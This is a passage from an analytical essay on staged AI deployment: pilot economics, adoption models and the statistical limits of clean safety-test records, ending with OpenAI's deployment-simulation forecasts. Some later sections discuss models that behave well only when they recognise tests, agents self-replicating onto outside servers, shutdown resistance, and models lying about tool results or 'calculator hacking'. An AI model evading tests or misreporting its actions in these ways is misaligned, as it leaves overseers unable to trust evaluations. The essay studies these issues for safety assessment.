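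He also finds that faster progress in AI can be a reason to delay full installation, because a company that installs today's system may get only part of next year's improvement, while one that waits can get all of it.

Tewari is a venture investor who writes from the point of view of a business customer. If the customer's pilot fails, the customer loses at most what it spent on the pilot. He cites the management scholars Adner and Levinthal, who warn that a series of decisions counts as a real option only if the right to continue is credible, the possible loss is limited and there is a real decision to make later. Staged deployment can fail the last two conditions. A dangerous model might do great harm during the pilot, and if a company has already decided to release the model, its gates have no option value.

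### A pilot for a system that may be dangerous

The calculation changes when the possible loss is large. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer has a finished system with a 5 per cent chance of being dangerous. Releasing it gains 100 if it is safe and loses L if it is dangerous. The developer can first run a pilot, which costs 5. The pilot gives no false alarms, and it exposes a dangerous system with probability d, the detection probability. If the pilot exposes a danger, the developer drops the system.

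Immediate release is worth

0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × L.

A pilot, followed by release if nothing turns up, is worth

0.95 × 100 − 5 − 0.05 × (1 − d) × L.

Not deploying at all is worth zero.

If the loss is 1,000, immediate release is worth 45 and the pilot is worth 40 + 50d, where d is the share of dangerous systems the pilot detects. The pilot is worth more than immediate release if it detects over 10 per cent of them, so even a poor pilot can be worth running.

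If the loss is 10,000, immediate release is worth −405. The developer could also choose not to deploy, so a pilot is worthwhile only if it beats that option, which requires detecting at least 82 per cent of dangerous systems. Detecting just over 1 per cent would be enough to beat immediate release. If the loss is 100,000, the pilot has to detect over 98 per cent to beat not deploying.

The table also gives the value of a pilot that detects 59 per cent of dangerous systems. This is the detection rate calculated earlier, where five conditions must all hold and each holds nine times in ten.

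| Loss from a dangerous release | Immediate release | Pilot detecting 59% | Pilot detecting 90% | Detection needed to beat both alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 45 | 69.5 | 85 | 10% |
| 10,000 | −405 | −115 | 40 | 82% |
| 100,000 | −4,905 | −1,960 | −410 | 98.2% |

Staging can therefore be well worth doing even when it is unreliable. When the loss is 1,000, a pilot that misses four dangerous systems in ten still raises the value of the release by more than half. When the loss is 10,000, the same pilot is much better than immediate release but worse than doing nothing. Each time the loss grows tenfold, the share of dangerous systems that the pilot can miss and still be better than doing nothing falls to a tenth, from 18 per cent to 1.8 per cent and then to 0.18 per cent.

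A mediocre pilot can do harm if people take a clean result as permission to release. Suppose the loss is 10,000 and the pilot detects 70 per cent of dangerous systems. A clean result cuts the chance of danger from 5 per cent to about 1.6 per cent, but releasing the system would still lose about 57 on average. The developer should therefore not release the system whatever the pilot finds, and the 5 spent on the pilot is wasted. But if the developer would otherwise have released the system untested, the same pilot cuts the expected loss from 405 to 60. Whether a pilot helps depends partly on what the developer would have done without it.

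False alarms matter most when the potential loss is small. If the pilot wrongly flags one safe system in ten as dangerous, the required detection rate rises from 10 to 29 per cent when the loss is 1,000, but only from 82 to about 84 per cent when the loss is 10,000. So a developer who fears a very large loss should accept more false alarms if the pilot then misses fewer dangerous systems.

The example also assumes that nothing terrible happens during the pilot. If a dangerous system has a 2 per cent chance of doing its full damage at that stage, a loss of 1,000 reduces the pilot's expected value by only 1, which hardly matters. A loss of 100,000 reduces it by 100, more than the 90 that the pilot could be worth if it caught everything else. No detection probability would then justify the pilot, and the developer would have to contain the system better before running one. This matters for internal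 deployment, where a model may have more access than it will ever have in public.

All of this depends on d, which a developer doesn't know in advance and can't simply read off a clean record.

### Does danger show itself without use?

Economists who model how AI spreads through an economy disagree about how fast it should spread. Much of the disagreement stems from different assumptions about how people find out that a technology is harmful.

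Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy of many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster but may turn out to be harmful. In their numerical example, the chance that it is harmful starts at 20 per cent, and any harm comes to light after 20 years on average. Sectors already using the technology then suffer damage, and each has an even chance of being unable to switch back. Each year without harm lowers the chance that the technology is harmful, to about 8 per cent after 20 years and about 3 per cent after 40.

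The best policy in this model is to adopt the new technology gradually, starting with the sectors where harm would be smallest. If the old technology improves by 2 per cent a year and the new one by 2.6 per cent, full adoption should take about 40 years. Under Acemoglu and Lensman's formula, no sector should switch for roughly the first 18 years, and fewer than a third should have switched after 30.

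If the new technology improves by 3.8 per cent a year, full adoption should take longer, almost 60 years. Under the model's assumptions, damage grows in proportion to the technology's power, so faster improvement also means a worse disaster. A short delay also forgoes relatively little when most of the benefit lies in a rapidly growing future.

These long waits depend on the numbers chosen. They are long partly because the two technologies start out equally good, so early adopters gain almost nothing. But the direction of the effect seems likely to carry over, so if harm grows with ability, rapid progress is a reason for caution as well as enthusiasm.

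Acemoglu and Lensman also find that private firms will usually adopt too fast, because they bear only part of the damage. In the pilot example, if a dangerous release would cause a loss of 10,000 to the world but only 1,000 to the developer, the developer will base its decision on the 1,000. With a pilot that detects 59 per cent of dangerous systems, the company can expect to gain 69.5, while the world as a whole can expect to lose 115. One remedy Acemoglu and Lensman consider is to bar the technology from the most dangerous sectors until enough time has passed without a disaster.

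In their model, people learn about the risk as time passes without harm, whether or not anyone uses the technology. Fisher and Hanemann had made a similar assumption about lakes, where knowledge comes with time or from separate research. Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, thinks a great deal depends on this assumption. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), he calls this kind of learning "lab learning" and contrasts it with learning by doing, in which people can discover harm only by using the technology and are more likely to discover it the more they use it.

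A made-up case that fits his assumptions has two periods. Full use of AI brings a benefit of 1 in each period, but if AI is harmful it also does damage of 10 in each. A planner who expected to learn nothing would adopt AI only if the chance of harm were below 10 per cent.

Suppose the chance that AI is harmful is 15 per cent and people can abandon it later. Full adoption now loses 0.5 on average in the first period, but it reveals for certain whether AI is harmful. The planner then keeps AI only if it is harmless, which is worth 0.85 on average. The total is a gain of 0.35, so a planner who expects AI to do more harm than good on average should still adopt it at once to find out whether it is harmful.

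If people cannot undo in the second period what they adopt in the first, the planner should adopt nothing at a 15 per cent chance of harm. At 11 per cent, the planner should start at about 45 per cent of full scale, but would adopt nothing if there were no chance to learn. At 9 per cent, full adoption would be worthwhile even without learning, yet the planner should hold back to about 56 per cent. So when adoption is irreversible, the prospect of learning leads a planner who would otherwise adopt fully to start smaller, and it can lead one who would otherwise adopt nothing to start at partial scale.

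Neither paper refutes the other. Acemoglu and Lensman concede that early adoption might help people learn, though it might also increase the risk, and they suggest that later work study experiments in a few sectors. Gans agrees that irreversibility is a reason for caution. Developers learn both in the lab, as when OpenAI replays old coding sessions to test a new model, and by doing, as when its staff use the model for real work. Gans expects the lab to be a good guide when conditions there resemble the outside world, and a worse one when people change their behaviour in response to the technology. For example, a social media algorithm might look harmless in a short trial but have wider effects once everyone uses it.

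The possibility of an irreversible catastrophe weakens both arguments. It lengthens the wait in Acemoglu and Lensman's model. With the slower rate of improvement, their formula implies that a sector facing damage of fifty times its output should wait about 38 years longer than one facing damage of five times its output. But waiting helps in the model only because warnings arrive even if nobody has adopted the technology. If a dangerous AI shows no warning signs until it has real power, we learn very little from the years before it has any.

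Gans's case for speed suffers more. "Reversible" in his model means that people can stop using AI, not that they can undo what it has already done. They may learn that AI is harmful from the harm itself, and that lesson is useful only if there is a second period in which to apply it. Even if there is, the value of learning doesn't grow as fast as the potential damage. If the damage in the example were 1,000 instead of 10, the planner could accept a 0.2 per cent chance of harm with learning and a 0.1 per cent chance without it. However, Gans was writing about harms such as lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks, not catastrophe.

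His model is also less favourable to small stages than it looks. A release at 1 per cent of full scale does 1 per cent of the damage and has a 1 per cent chance of revealing the problem, so a small release reveals no more for the damage it does than a large one. When adoption is reversible, the best choice is always to release fully or not at all. Staging is useful when a small release has a more than proportionate chance of revealing the problem, as it does with ordinary faults. A bug that affects one user in a thousand at random is almost certain to turn up among the first ten thousand, even if a million people will eventually use the product. But if a system behaves well until it has enough power, the first 1 per cent of its release may reveal nothing.

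A later model, *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024), assumes the same kind of learning and concludes that making firms pay for harm afterwards often works better than restricting them beforehand. It gives leaded petrol as an example of a technology whose harms led governments to force a change. In the main version of the model, though, the harm is never greater than the output of a technology that has advanced two steps, so further progress can make even a harmful technology worth keeping. Liability also requires a company that can pay and a court that can make it pay, so the threat of a lawsuit is too weak when the loss would be larger than everything the company owns.

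### Patches, pivots and silence

Most AI releases are partly reversible. Buhai (2025), in *Real Option AI*, tries to explain the pattern he describes in their timing: a quiet spell, a burst of small updates, another quiet spell and then a major change. He divides releases into patches and pivots. A patch, such as a fine-tune (a small round of extra training) or a price change, is cheap and easy to reverse. A pivot, such as a new base model, is expensive and harder to reverse.

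In his model, the company privately knows its position in technology and reputation, while outsiders see only the noisy results it chooses to publish. The company issues a patch if its position falls to a lower threshold and pivots if it rises to an upper one. Each move costs a fixed amount and takes the company to a new position. Customers form an opinion of the product from the published results and adopt it once that opinion is good enough.

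The company also controls how often it publishes. Near a trigger, it does best to stop publishing briefly, which steadies public opinion and lets it act decisively instead of wavering between acting and waiting. Buhai therefore predicts that just before a major release, companies will publish fewer evaluation results, release notes and safety reports, and that the results they do publish will vary less. Both the amount published and the variation in results should jump at the release.

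This prediction has not yet been tested. Buhai proposes testing it by counting each company's publications every month and comparing the months before major releases with other months, after adjusting for differences between companies and for the time of year. If the count stays flat or rises before a release, the prediction is wrong. He also expects patches to be frequent after a major release, but not before it.

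If he is right, outsiders receive the least new information just before the company takes the step that is hardest to reverse. A customer or regulator trying to judge the next stage from publications would have to rely on old ones.

If a company disclosed less for a while, that wouldn't show it was hiding a danger. In Buhai's model the company announces its quiet periods in advance, so everyone knows that the silence isn't a sign of bad news, and he thinks regulators could safely allow short ones if they capped the total. A real company might stop publishing without warning because its staff are busy, because it is saving good results for the launch or because it has found something it would rather not discuss, and nobody could tell which from a count of its publications.

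## How much a clean stage can prove

Whether a pilot is worth running depends on how often it would expose a dangerous system, and developers seldom know that. After a good stage, they have a record of some number of uses with no serious failures. Statisticians worked out long ago how much such a record can show about drugs and aircraft software, and researchers have recently begun doing the same for AI.

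### From no failures to a failure rate

Suppose a system fails with the same small probability p each time someone uses it, and each use is independent of the others. The chance of n uses in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The larger p is, the more surprising a clean record becomes. To find the value of p at which a clean record would happen only one time in twenty, set

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

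p ≈ 3/n.

Under the rule of three, 3/n is a 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate after n uses without a failure. For 99 per cent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. Drug regulators require companies to use the rule when a suspected side effect never appeared in trials, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. If 1,500 patients take a drug and none has a particular reaction, as many as one patient in 500 might still be prone to it.

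A million clean uses of an AI system are therefore compatible with a failure rate of three in a million. Over the next billion uses, that rate would produce 3,000 failures. The true number may be zero, but a million clean uses can't establish that. By the same arithmetic, if each stage of a rollout has ten times as many uses as the last, a clean stage is compatible with about 30 failures in the next one, however far the rollout has gone.

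The rule also requires an accurate n. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers who see the phrase "no serious adverse effects were seen" to ask how thoroughly anyone looked, how many patients took part and for how long. AI developers don't always report this kind of information. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that a reported rate of 0 per cent, without the number of trials or a rounding rule, might not mean zero failures.

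Near-copies of a test provide less evidence than the same number of independent tests. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies a standard correction that divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of prompts written from each template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of only 0.1, a thousand prompts carry roughly as much information as 290 independent ones. Kaur also describes a test in which Anthropic sampled five answers to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts drew a bad answer. Readers can use that count to estimate the share of prompts that draw a bad answer, but not the share of answers that are bad, which is the rate users would encounter.

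Kaur mainly aims to defend clean results where that is justified. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. A model that misbehaved on one prompt in 100 would pass all of them only 0.5 per cent of the time, so a clean run is strong evidence against a fault that common. But a model that misbehaved on one in 10,000 would still pass them all 95 per cent of the time.

### From a clean record to a belief

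At a gate, the developer wants to know how likely it is that this particular system is dangerous, given that the stage found nothing. Bayes' rule gives the answer. If safe systems always pass, and d is the stage's detection probability, the chance of danger after a clean stage is

prior × (1 − d) / [prior × (1 − d) + (1 − prior)].

With a prior of 5 per cent, 50 of every 1,000 systems are dangerous. A stage that detects half of them stops 25 and passes 975, of which 25 are dangerous. The chance that a system which passes is dangerous is then 2.6 per cent, down from 5 per cent. If the stage detects 90 per cent of the dangerous systems, it passes 955, of which five are dangerous, and the chance falls to 0.5 per cent.

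Both the length of a stage and the kind of fault affect d. For a fault that occurs at random with probability p per use, d over n uses is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A stage of a thousand uses has a 63 per cent chance of exposing a fault that occurs once in a thousand uses, and a 0.1 per cent chance of exposing one that occurs once in a million. A developer who initially thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the rarer fault is present should still put that chance at 4.995 per cent after a clean stage.

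Skilled testers can learn much more from fewer trials. In Kaur's example, a team of attackers succeeds against 90 per cent of dangerous models and 10 per cent of acceptable ones. If the team fails against a model, the odds that the model is dangerous fall ninefold. It would take about 4,400 ordinary prompts to shift the odds as much between a model that misbehaves once in 1,000 prompts and one that misbehaves once in 2,000. But a developer has to know that the attackers would succeed against 90 per cent of dangerous models, and can find out only by testing them on a model already known to have the dangerous ability. Kaur reports that laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never publish the success rate.

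Several weak stages might add up to a strong one. If three stages each detect half of dangerous systems, and their misses are independent, together they miss

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5 per cent.

If each stage's misses were independent of the others', three clean stages would lower the chance of danger from 5 per cent to about 0.65 per cent. But if all three stages miss the same dangerous systems, together they still miss 50 per cent of them, and the chance of danger stays at 2.6 per cent, the same as after the first stage.

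Stages can fail together even when they share no flaw, simply because some dangers are harder to see than others. Imagine that half of dangerous systems are easy cases, which any stage catches 90 per cent of the time, and the other half are hard cases, which any stage catches 10 per cent of the time. Each stage still detects half of dangerous systems on average. Three of them miss

0.5 × 0.1³ + 0.5 × 0.9³ ≈ 36.5 per cent,

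and nearly all the misses are hard cases.

Software engineers ran into this when they tried to make reliable systems out of unreliable programs. They had separate teams write versions of the same program and let the versions vote, hoping that no two would be wrong at once. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) describes an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. On average a version failed on 0.07 per cent of the inputs, but versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives a reason. An input that makes one version fail is probably difficult, so another version is more likely to fail on it too.

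In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini found clear evidence that using multiple versions of software gives some gain over a single version. Extra deployment stages presumably help too, and help more if they differ. A developer who uses the same AI monitor in closed testing, in internal deployment and after release will miss the same things at each stage.

### Software that must almost never fail

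Aviation rules require that a critical system on an airliner cause a catastrophic failure less than once in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini cite a calculation that, even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure from a single system, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

Butler and Finelli, of NASA, asked how long testing would take to demonstrate that sort of reliability. They took a system with a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, which would fail about once in ten billion hours. Testers running one copy day and night should expect to wait over a million years for the first failure, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies. Even then, one failure is too few for a good estimate of the failure rate.

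Finding and fixing bugs during testing doesn't shorten the testing time enough. Butler and Finelli used data from a program that failed on 98 per cent of inputs after its first repair and on 0.08 per cent after its sixth. If the trend continued, the program would be good enough after 23 repairs, but the testers would need about 340,000 years to find the last of those bugs. Common bugs show up early, and the rarer ones that remain take longer and longer to find. Littlewood and Strigini mention data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

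Littlewood and Strigini also work out what a person who starts with no opinion should believe after t₀ hours without a failure. The chance that the system will run for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 clean hours, the chance of another 1,000 clean hours is one in two, and the chance of another million is about one in a thousand. Anyone who is confident of a million hours after so short a test must have been nearly as confident before it, and Littlewood and Strigini doubt that the usual grounds for such confidence are good enough. A developer's past successes are one of those grounds. If a method has worked n times out of n, the same approach puts the chance that it works next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2). A company with ten safe models behind it therefore has a one in twelve chance that the eleventh won't be safe. The company may well know things that justify better odds than the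 ten releases alone do.

Later engineers still face these limits. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the 2010 edition of IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, still recognises that ultra-high reliability is very hard to demonstrate by statistical testing. British nuclear inspectors' guidelines never let plant designers assume that safety software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so designers had to add separate protections. In staged deployment, that would mean keeping each resource grant small enough that people could survive failures at the highest rate that testing has not ruled out.

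### Kinds of failure nobody has seen

Few AI systems get through a stage without any failures at all. Usually the developer sees several kinds, fixes or plans for them, and worries about the kinds that haven't appeared. A method that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's, estimates the chance that the next use will show a new kind:

number of kinds seen exactly once / number of uses.

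To see why, we can treat any one of the recorded uses as if it came last. It would have shown a new kind of failure only if that kind appeared nowhere else in the record. The estimate is the share of uses that meet this condition. If 10,000 sessions with a coding assistant produced 40 kinds of failure, and 12 of those kinds appeared only once, the chance that the next session shows a new kind is about 12 in 10,000. If no failure has appeared, the estimate is zero, and the developer should go back to the rule of three for an upper bound.

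A developer who keeps checking the estimate and stops testing as soon as it looks good tends to stop on a lucky run. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) fixes this with an imaginary gambler who bets after every session that the chance of a new kind of failure has dropped below some target. The gambler loses money when a new kind turns up and gains a little otherwise. Once the winnings reach twenty times the stake, the developer can stop with at most a 5 per cent risk of stopping too early.

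Li and colleagues tried this on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, whose failures they sorted into 538 kinds. At the start, roughly 15 per cent of sessions would have shown a kind of failure not yet seen. Certifying that this figure was below 10 per cent took about 3,000 sessions on average, which is a fairly long trial. Most developers would want a much lower figure, and certifying that would take much longer because the remaining kinds are rarer.

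The method counts kinds of failure without regard to how much harm they do. Li and colleagues accept that if an event too rare to detect could do unlimited damage, no amount of sampling can put an upper limit on the expected harm.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from small samples

A clean test doesn't show how likely a harmful answer was. Two prompts may both have produced harmless answers, but one might produce a harmful answer once in a thousand tries and the other once in a billion. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, measured these probabilities and used them to predict failures that hadn't happened yet. Their starting point was that evaluation sets hold hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models answer billions a day.

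Jones and colleagues estimated, for each test query, the probability p that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. Most of the risk comes from the few worst queries, so they looked only at the ten highest probabilities. Extreme value theory describes how the largest value in a sample tends to grow as the sample does. If the tail has a common shape known as Gumbel, plotting −ln(−ln p) against the logarithm of the number of queries gives a straight line. They fitted that line to the ten worst queries and extended it to larger numbers of queries.

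Suppose the worst query in 100 draws a harmful answer one time in 10⁶, and the worst in 1,000 draws one time in 10⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps shrinking by a third with every tenfold increase in the number of queries, the worst of 10,000 queries will draw a harmful answer about one time in 460, and the worst of 100,000 about one time in 60. A developer who saw no harmful answers in the first thousand queries could therefore predict some in the first hundred thousand.

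Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models from 2024, mainly with requests for instructions on making dangerous chemicals and biological substances. From sets of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the probability of a harmful answer to the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72 per cent of the time, and 86 per cent when they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000. The forecasts were too low in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries. In other tests they forecast the total risk over up to 500,000 queries, and the longest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many queries as the sample.

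They also gave a model multiple-choice questions about seeking power, resisting shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. The forecast of the highest probability of a bad choice was off by 5 percentage points on average. It was off by 14 points on questions where no prompt in the sample had made the bad choice the more likely one, which are the cases where a developer most needs a forecast.

Finding out that a query fails once in a million tries may take millions of tries. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) proposes steering a copy of the model towards harmful answers, counting those answers, and correcting the count for the steering.

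This is the most useful of these methods for staging because it gives some warning before the first failure. But it works only if small samples show faint signs of the fault. If a system's chance of misbehaving is zero in every test, the method has nothing to extrapolate from. Even the longest forecasts covered far less than a single day's use of a popular model. Popular models build up a record within days that would have taken Butler and Finelli's testers centuries, but only after general release.

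### When later uses are different

All of these methods assume that later uses resemble earlier ones. Kaur shows what can happen when they don't. Suppose a fault appears only with one kind of request, which makes up almost none of the tests but almost all of the real use. The tests can then come back clean, however many are run, while the system fails nearly every time in real use. Kaur compared two popular sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 real queries from chatbot users and found that the test prompts resembled one another over three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. The test prompts may still resemble what attackers send, but Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks to check them against. OpenAI tries to make its tests more like real use by replaying past conversations with a new model.

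The assumption fails most clearly when a model is given new resources. A model without access to a payment account can't misuse one, so its clean record is no evidence of whether it would. Li and colleagues can correct for differences between testing and use, but only if the developer knows how large they are. If a kind of task is ten times as common in real use as in testing, each test of it has to count ten times, and the developer may need about ten times as many tests. If the task never appears in testing, no multiplier can correct for that. More testing can fix this if it includes the new resource, for instance through a dummy account with fake money. It works less well for resources that are hard to fake, such as authority over a large organisation.

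Longer tasks are more likely to fail even if nothing else changes, because they have more steps that can go wrong. A million steps without a failure put a ceiling of three in a million on the failure rate per step, but at that rate a task of 10,000 steps would still go wrong 3 per cent of the time. Some faults may also depend on length itself, appearing only after hours of work.

A clean stage also proves less if the agent can build on partial success. Evaluators often divide a dangerous task, such as an agent setting itself up on outside servers, into milestones and test each one separately. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) consider an agent that failed all ten attempts at each of four milestones, and calculate how many further attempts it could make before its chance of completing the whole task might exceed 1 per cent. The answer is 169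 if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but only 10 if it keeps its progress.

The gap is so wide because an agent that starts over after each failure needs four successes in a row, while one that keeps its progress needs only four in total. With a 10 per cent chance of success at each attempt, 100 attempts give the first agent less than a 1 per cent chance of finishing and the second more than a 99 per cent chance. Both figures hold only if the agent is no better at each milestone in real use than it was in the test, which the test can't check.

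Testing can fix most of this if the tests run as long as the real tasks, but the cost rises steeply. After thirty week-long tasks with no failures, the failure rate per task could still be as high as about 10 per cent. Lowering that limit to one in a thousand takes 3,000 tasks with no failures, which a developer could run in parallel if it was willing to pay for the computing power and for someone to check the results.

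Testing is much harder when a system behaves differently while being watched. If a dangerous system recognises every test and behaves well in all of them, it is as likely as a safe one to produce a clean record. By Bayes' rule, a 5 per cent suspicion that the system is dangerous then stays at 5 per cent after ten tests or ten million. Kaur notes that even the attackers' success rate against a reference model becomes misleading, because the reference model may not have changed its behaviour when tested.

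If the system sometimes fails to recognise a test, more testing helps a little. Suppose it behaves well in the 99 per cent of tests it recognises and misbehaves at its usual rate in the rest. A million clean tests then provide only as much evidence as 10,000 clean tests it can't recognise, so the upper limit on its failure rate in real use is three in 10,000 instead of three in a million. A developer can make up for this by running a hundred times as many tests or by making the tests harder to recognise. Neither helps against a system that holds back until it is sure it isn't being tested, or until it has an opportunity that no tester would dare to offer.

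Developers would need a different kind of evidence for such a system, gathered by inspecting its internal workings or by monitoring real use in ways it can't detect.

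## Experiments on whether tests predict behaviour after release

A developer can check whether its tests predict real behaviour by writing down a forecast, releasing the model and counting what happens. OpenAI did roughly this with its GPT-5 series and published the results in June 2026. Other researchers have planted a fault in a model to see whether auditors who don't know what it is can find it.

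### Rehearsing a release

Most pre-deployment evaluations use questions that developers wrote themselves or past conversations that went badly. These show how a model handles hard cases, but they are a poor guide to how often it will misbehave in ordinary use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues instead simulated deployment in five steps.

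1. They took a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, stripped out details that could identify the user, cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and threw away the rest.
2. They had the unreleased model write the next reply.
3. An automated auditor searched the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had recorded before.
4. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, graded the replies for each known kind of misbehaviour. The share it flagged became the forecast, which the researchers then froze.
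5. After the release, the same grader applied the same instructions to real conversations with the new model, and the researchers compared the two rates.

The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from the deployments of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concerned harmful content, such as hate or help with violence, and the other nine were mostly kinds of dishonesty, such as lying about what a tool had returned.

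Williams and colleagues checked whether their forecast beat two alternatives. The first was a set of tests that OpenAI already used for launch decisions. These tests were built from real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved, and they covered nine of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The second was the assumption that the new model would misbehave exactly as often as the old one.

### Forecasts against outcomes

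The simulation usually predicted the direction of large changes correctly. Both methods covered 13 cases in which the real rate of a type of misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation got the direction right in 12 cases and the older tests in 7. Three of the older tests' six misses concerned extremist content. The older tests recorded no such failures for any of the four models, while the rate in real use went from 0.1 per 100,000 replies to 2.0, then 0.8, then 4.6.

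The 13 cases come from three releases, though, and the researchers ran the simulation for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 after the fact. Only the four GPT-5.4 cases were a blind test. The simulation got all four right, and the older tests got two. The team filed its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release, then improved the simulation and filed new ones on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The revised forecasts were therefore still blind, but they came too late to inform the decision to release.

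Over all three releases, forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. A high correlation is easy to get here, because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others in every model, and any forecast that gets the order roughly right will correlate well. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for a forecast that just repeats GPT-5.2's rates.

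Williams and colleagues had committed in advance to testing whether their forecasts for GPT-5.4 would beat the assumption of no change, and the forecasts did not. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds, but its average score, which measures how probable each forecast made the observed counts, was slightly worse. The table gives some of the hits and misses, in incidents per 100,000 replies.

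| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted a threefold rise in lying about tools, which an assumption of no change would have missed. But it also implied that GPT-5.4 would fabricate facts less than half as often as GPT-5.2, and GPT-5.4 actually fabricated them more often.

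Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation beat the assumption of no change in 8 of the 11 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Developers care most about these cases, but nobody knows before a release which ones they will be. An assumption of no change is also bound to perform poorly in cases picked because the rate changed.

The forecast was furthest off for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do sums while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 and the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times higher. This misbehaviour is minor, but the same error in forecasting a dangerous behaviour could make a release look acceptable when it wasn't. Williams and colleagues accept that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method for now.

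To find the cause of the errors, the researchers behind OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. The model and the conversations were the same as in real use, so any remaining gap had to come from the simulation, for example from tools that worked differently. These flaws in the simulation explained most of the largest errors. With a perfect imitation of the real setting, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold. Engineers can probably fix many of the flaws, and the typical error is already modest, with a median of 1.5-fold.

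Calculator hacking was also the only new fault the method found. It first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the researchers later detected it by running their automated audit on a simulated release of that model. The result is encouraging, but it involves a single, fairly common fault that they found in hindsight.

### What the rehearsal left out

The main study left out business accounts, OpenAI employees, software developers who use the models through OpenAI's programming interface, and Codex, its coding agent. It also left out conversations with attached files, temporary chats, and conversations from users who had opted out of sharing data. Because the new model wrote only one reply per conversation, the study could not show how the model behaves over a task of several hundred steps.

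This sample is reasonable for studying everyday misbehaviour, but it omits most of the settings where a dangerous system would do harm. The evidence is best for systems with access to the fewest resources. A chatbot that answers one message from a member of the public can give bad advice or lie, but it has little to misuse, while an agent working for hours inside a company's systems may have credentials, source code and a budget.

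The method can also miss rare faults. OpenAI says it can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than about one in 200,000 messages. The limit is higher for unknown kinds of misbehaviour, because Williams and colleagues assumed that the auditor would need about ten examples to be sure of noticing a new kind. With 700,000 conversations, they could rule out new kinds that occur in more than about one in 35,000 conversations. The rule of three would give a limit of about one in 230,000, but only if the auditor never overlooked a case.

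Replayed conversations also come from people using the old model, so they contain few requests that would test a new tool or ability.

OpenAI has started to extend the method to agents, which is hard because an agent's next step depends on files, websites and services that have since changed. Running an untested agent on live systems could also cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the tools, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. When that model had only basic information, a judge comparing a simulated session with a real one mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6 per cent of the time. When the model had the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to the network, this rose to 49.5 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected if the judge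 couldn't tell them apart.

They also tested how realistic the agent version was, and found that GPT-5.4, replaying its own coding sessions, misbehaved about as often as it had in reality. For the next model, GPT-5.5, they forecast more misbehaviour in most categories, but they published no comparison with its behaviour after release, so the agent version has not yet been shown to predict that behaviour.

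OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with Astra on 3 September, describes a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Six days later OpenAI amended the card to add that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings. Using the simulation is sensible if OpenAI treats it as one source of evidence among several.

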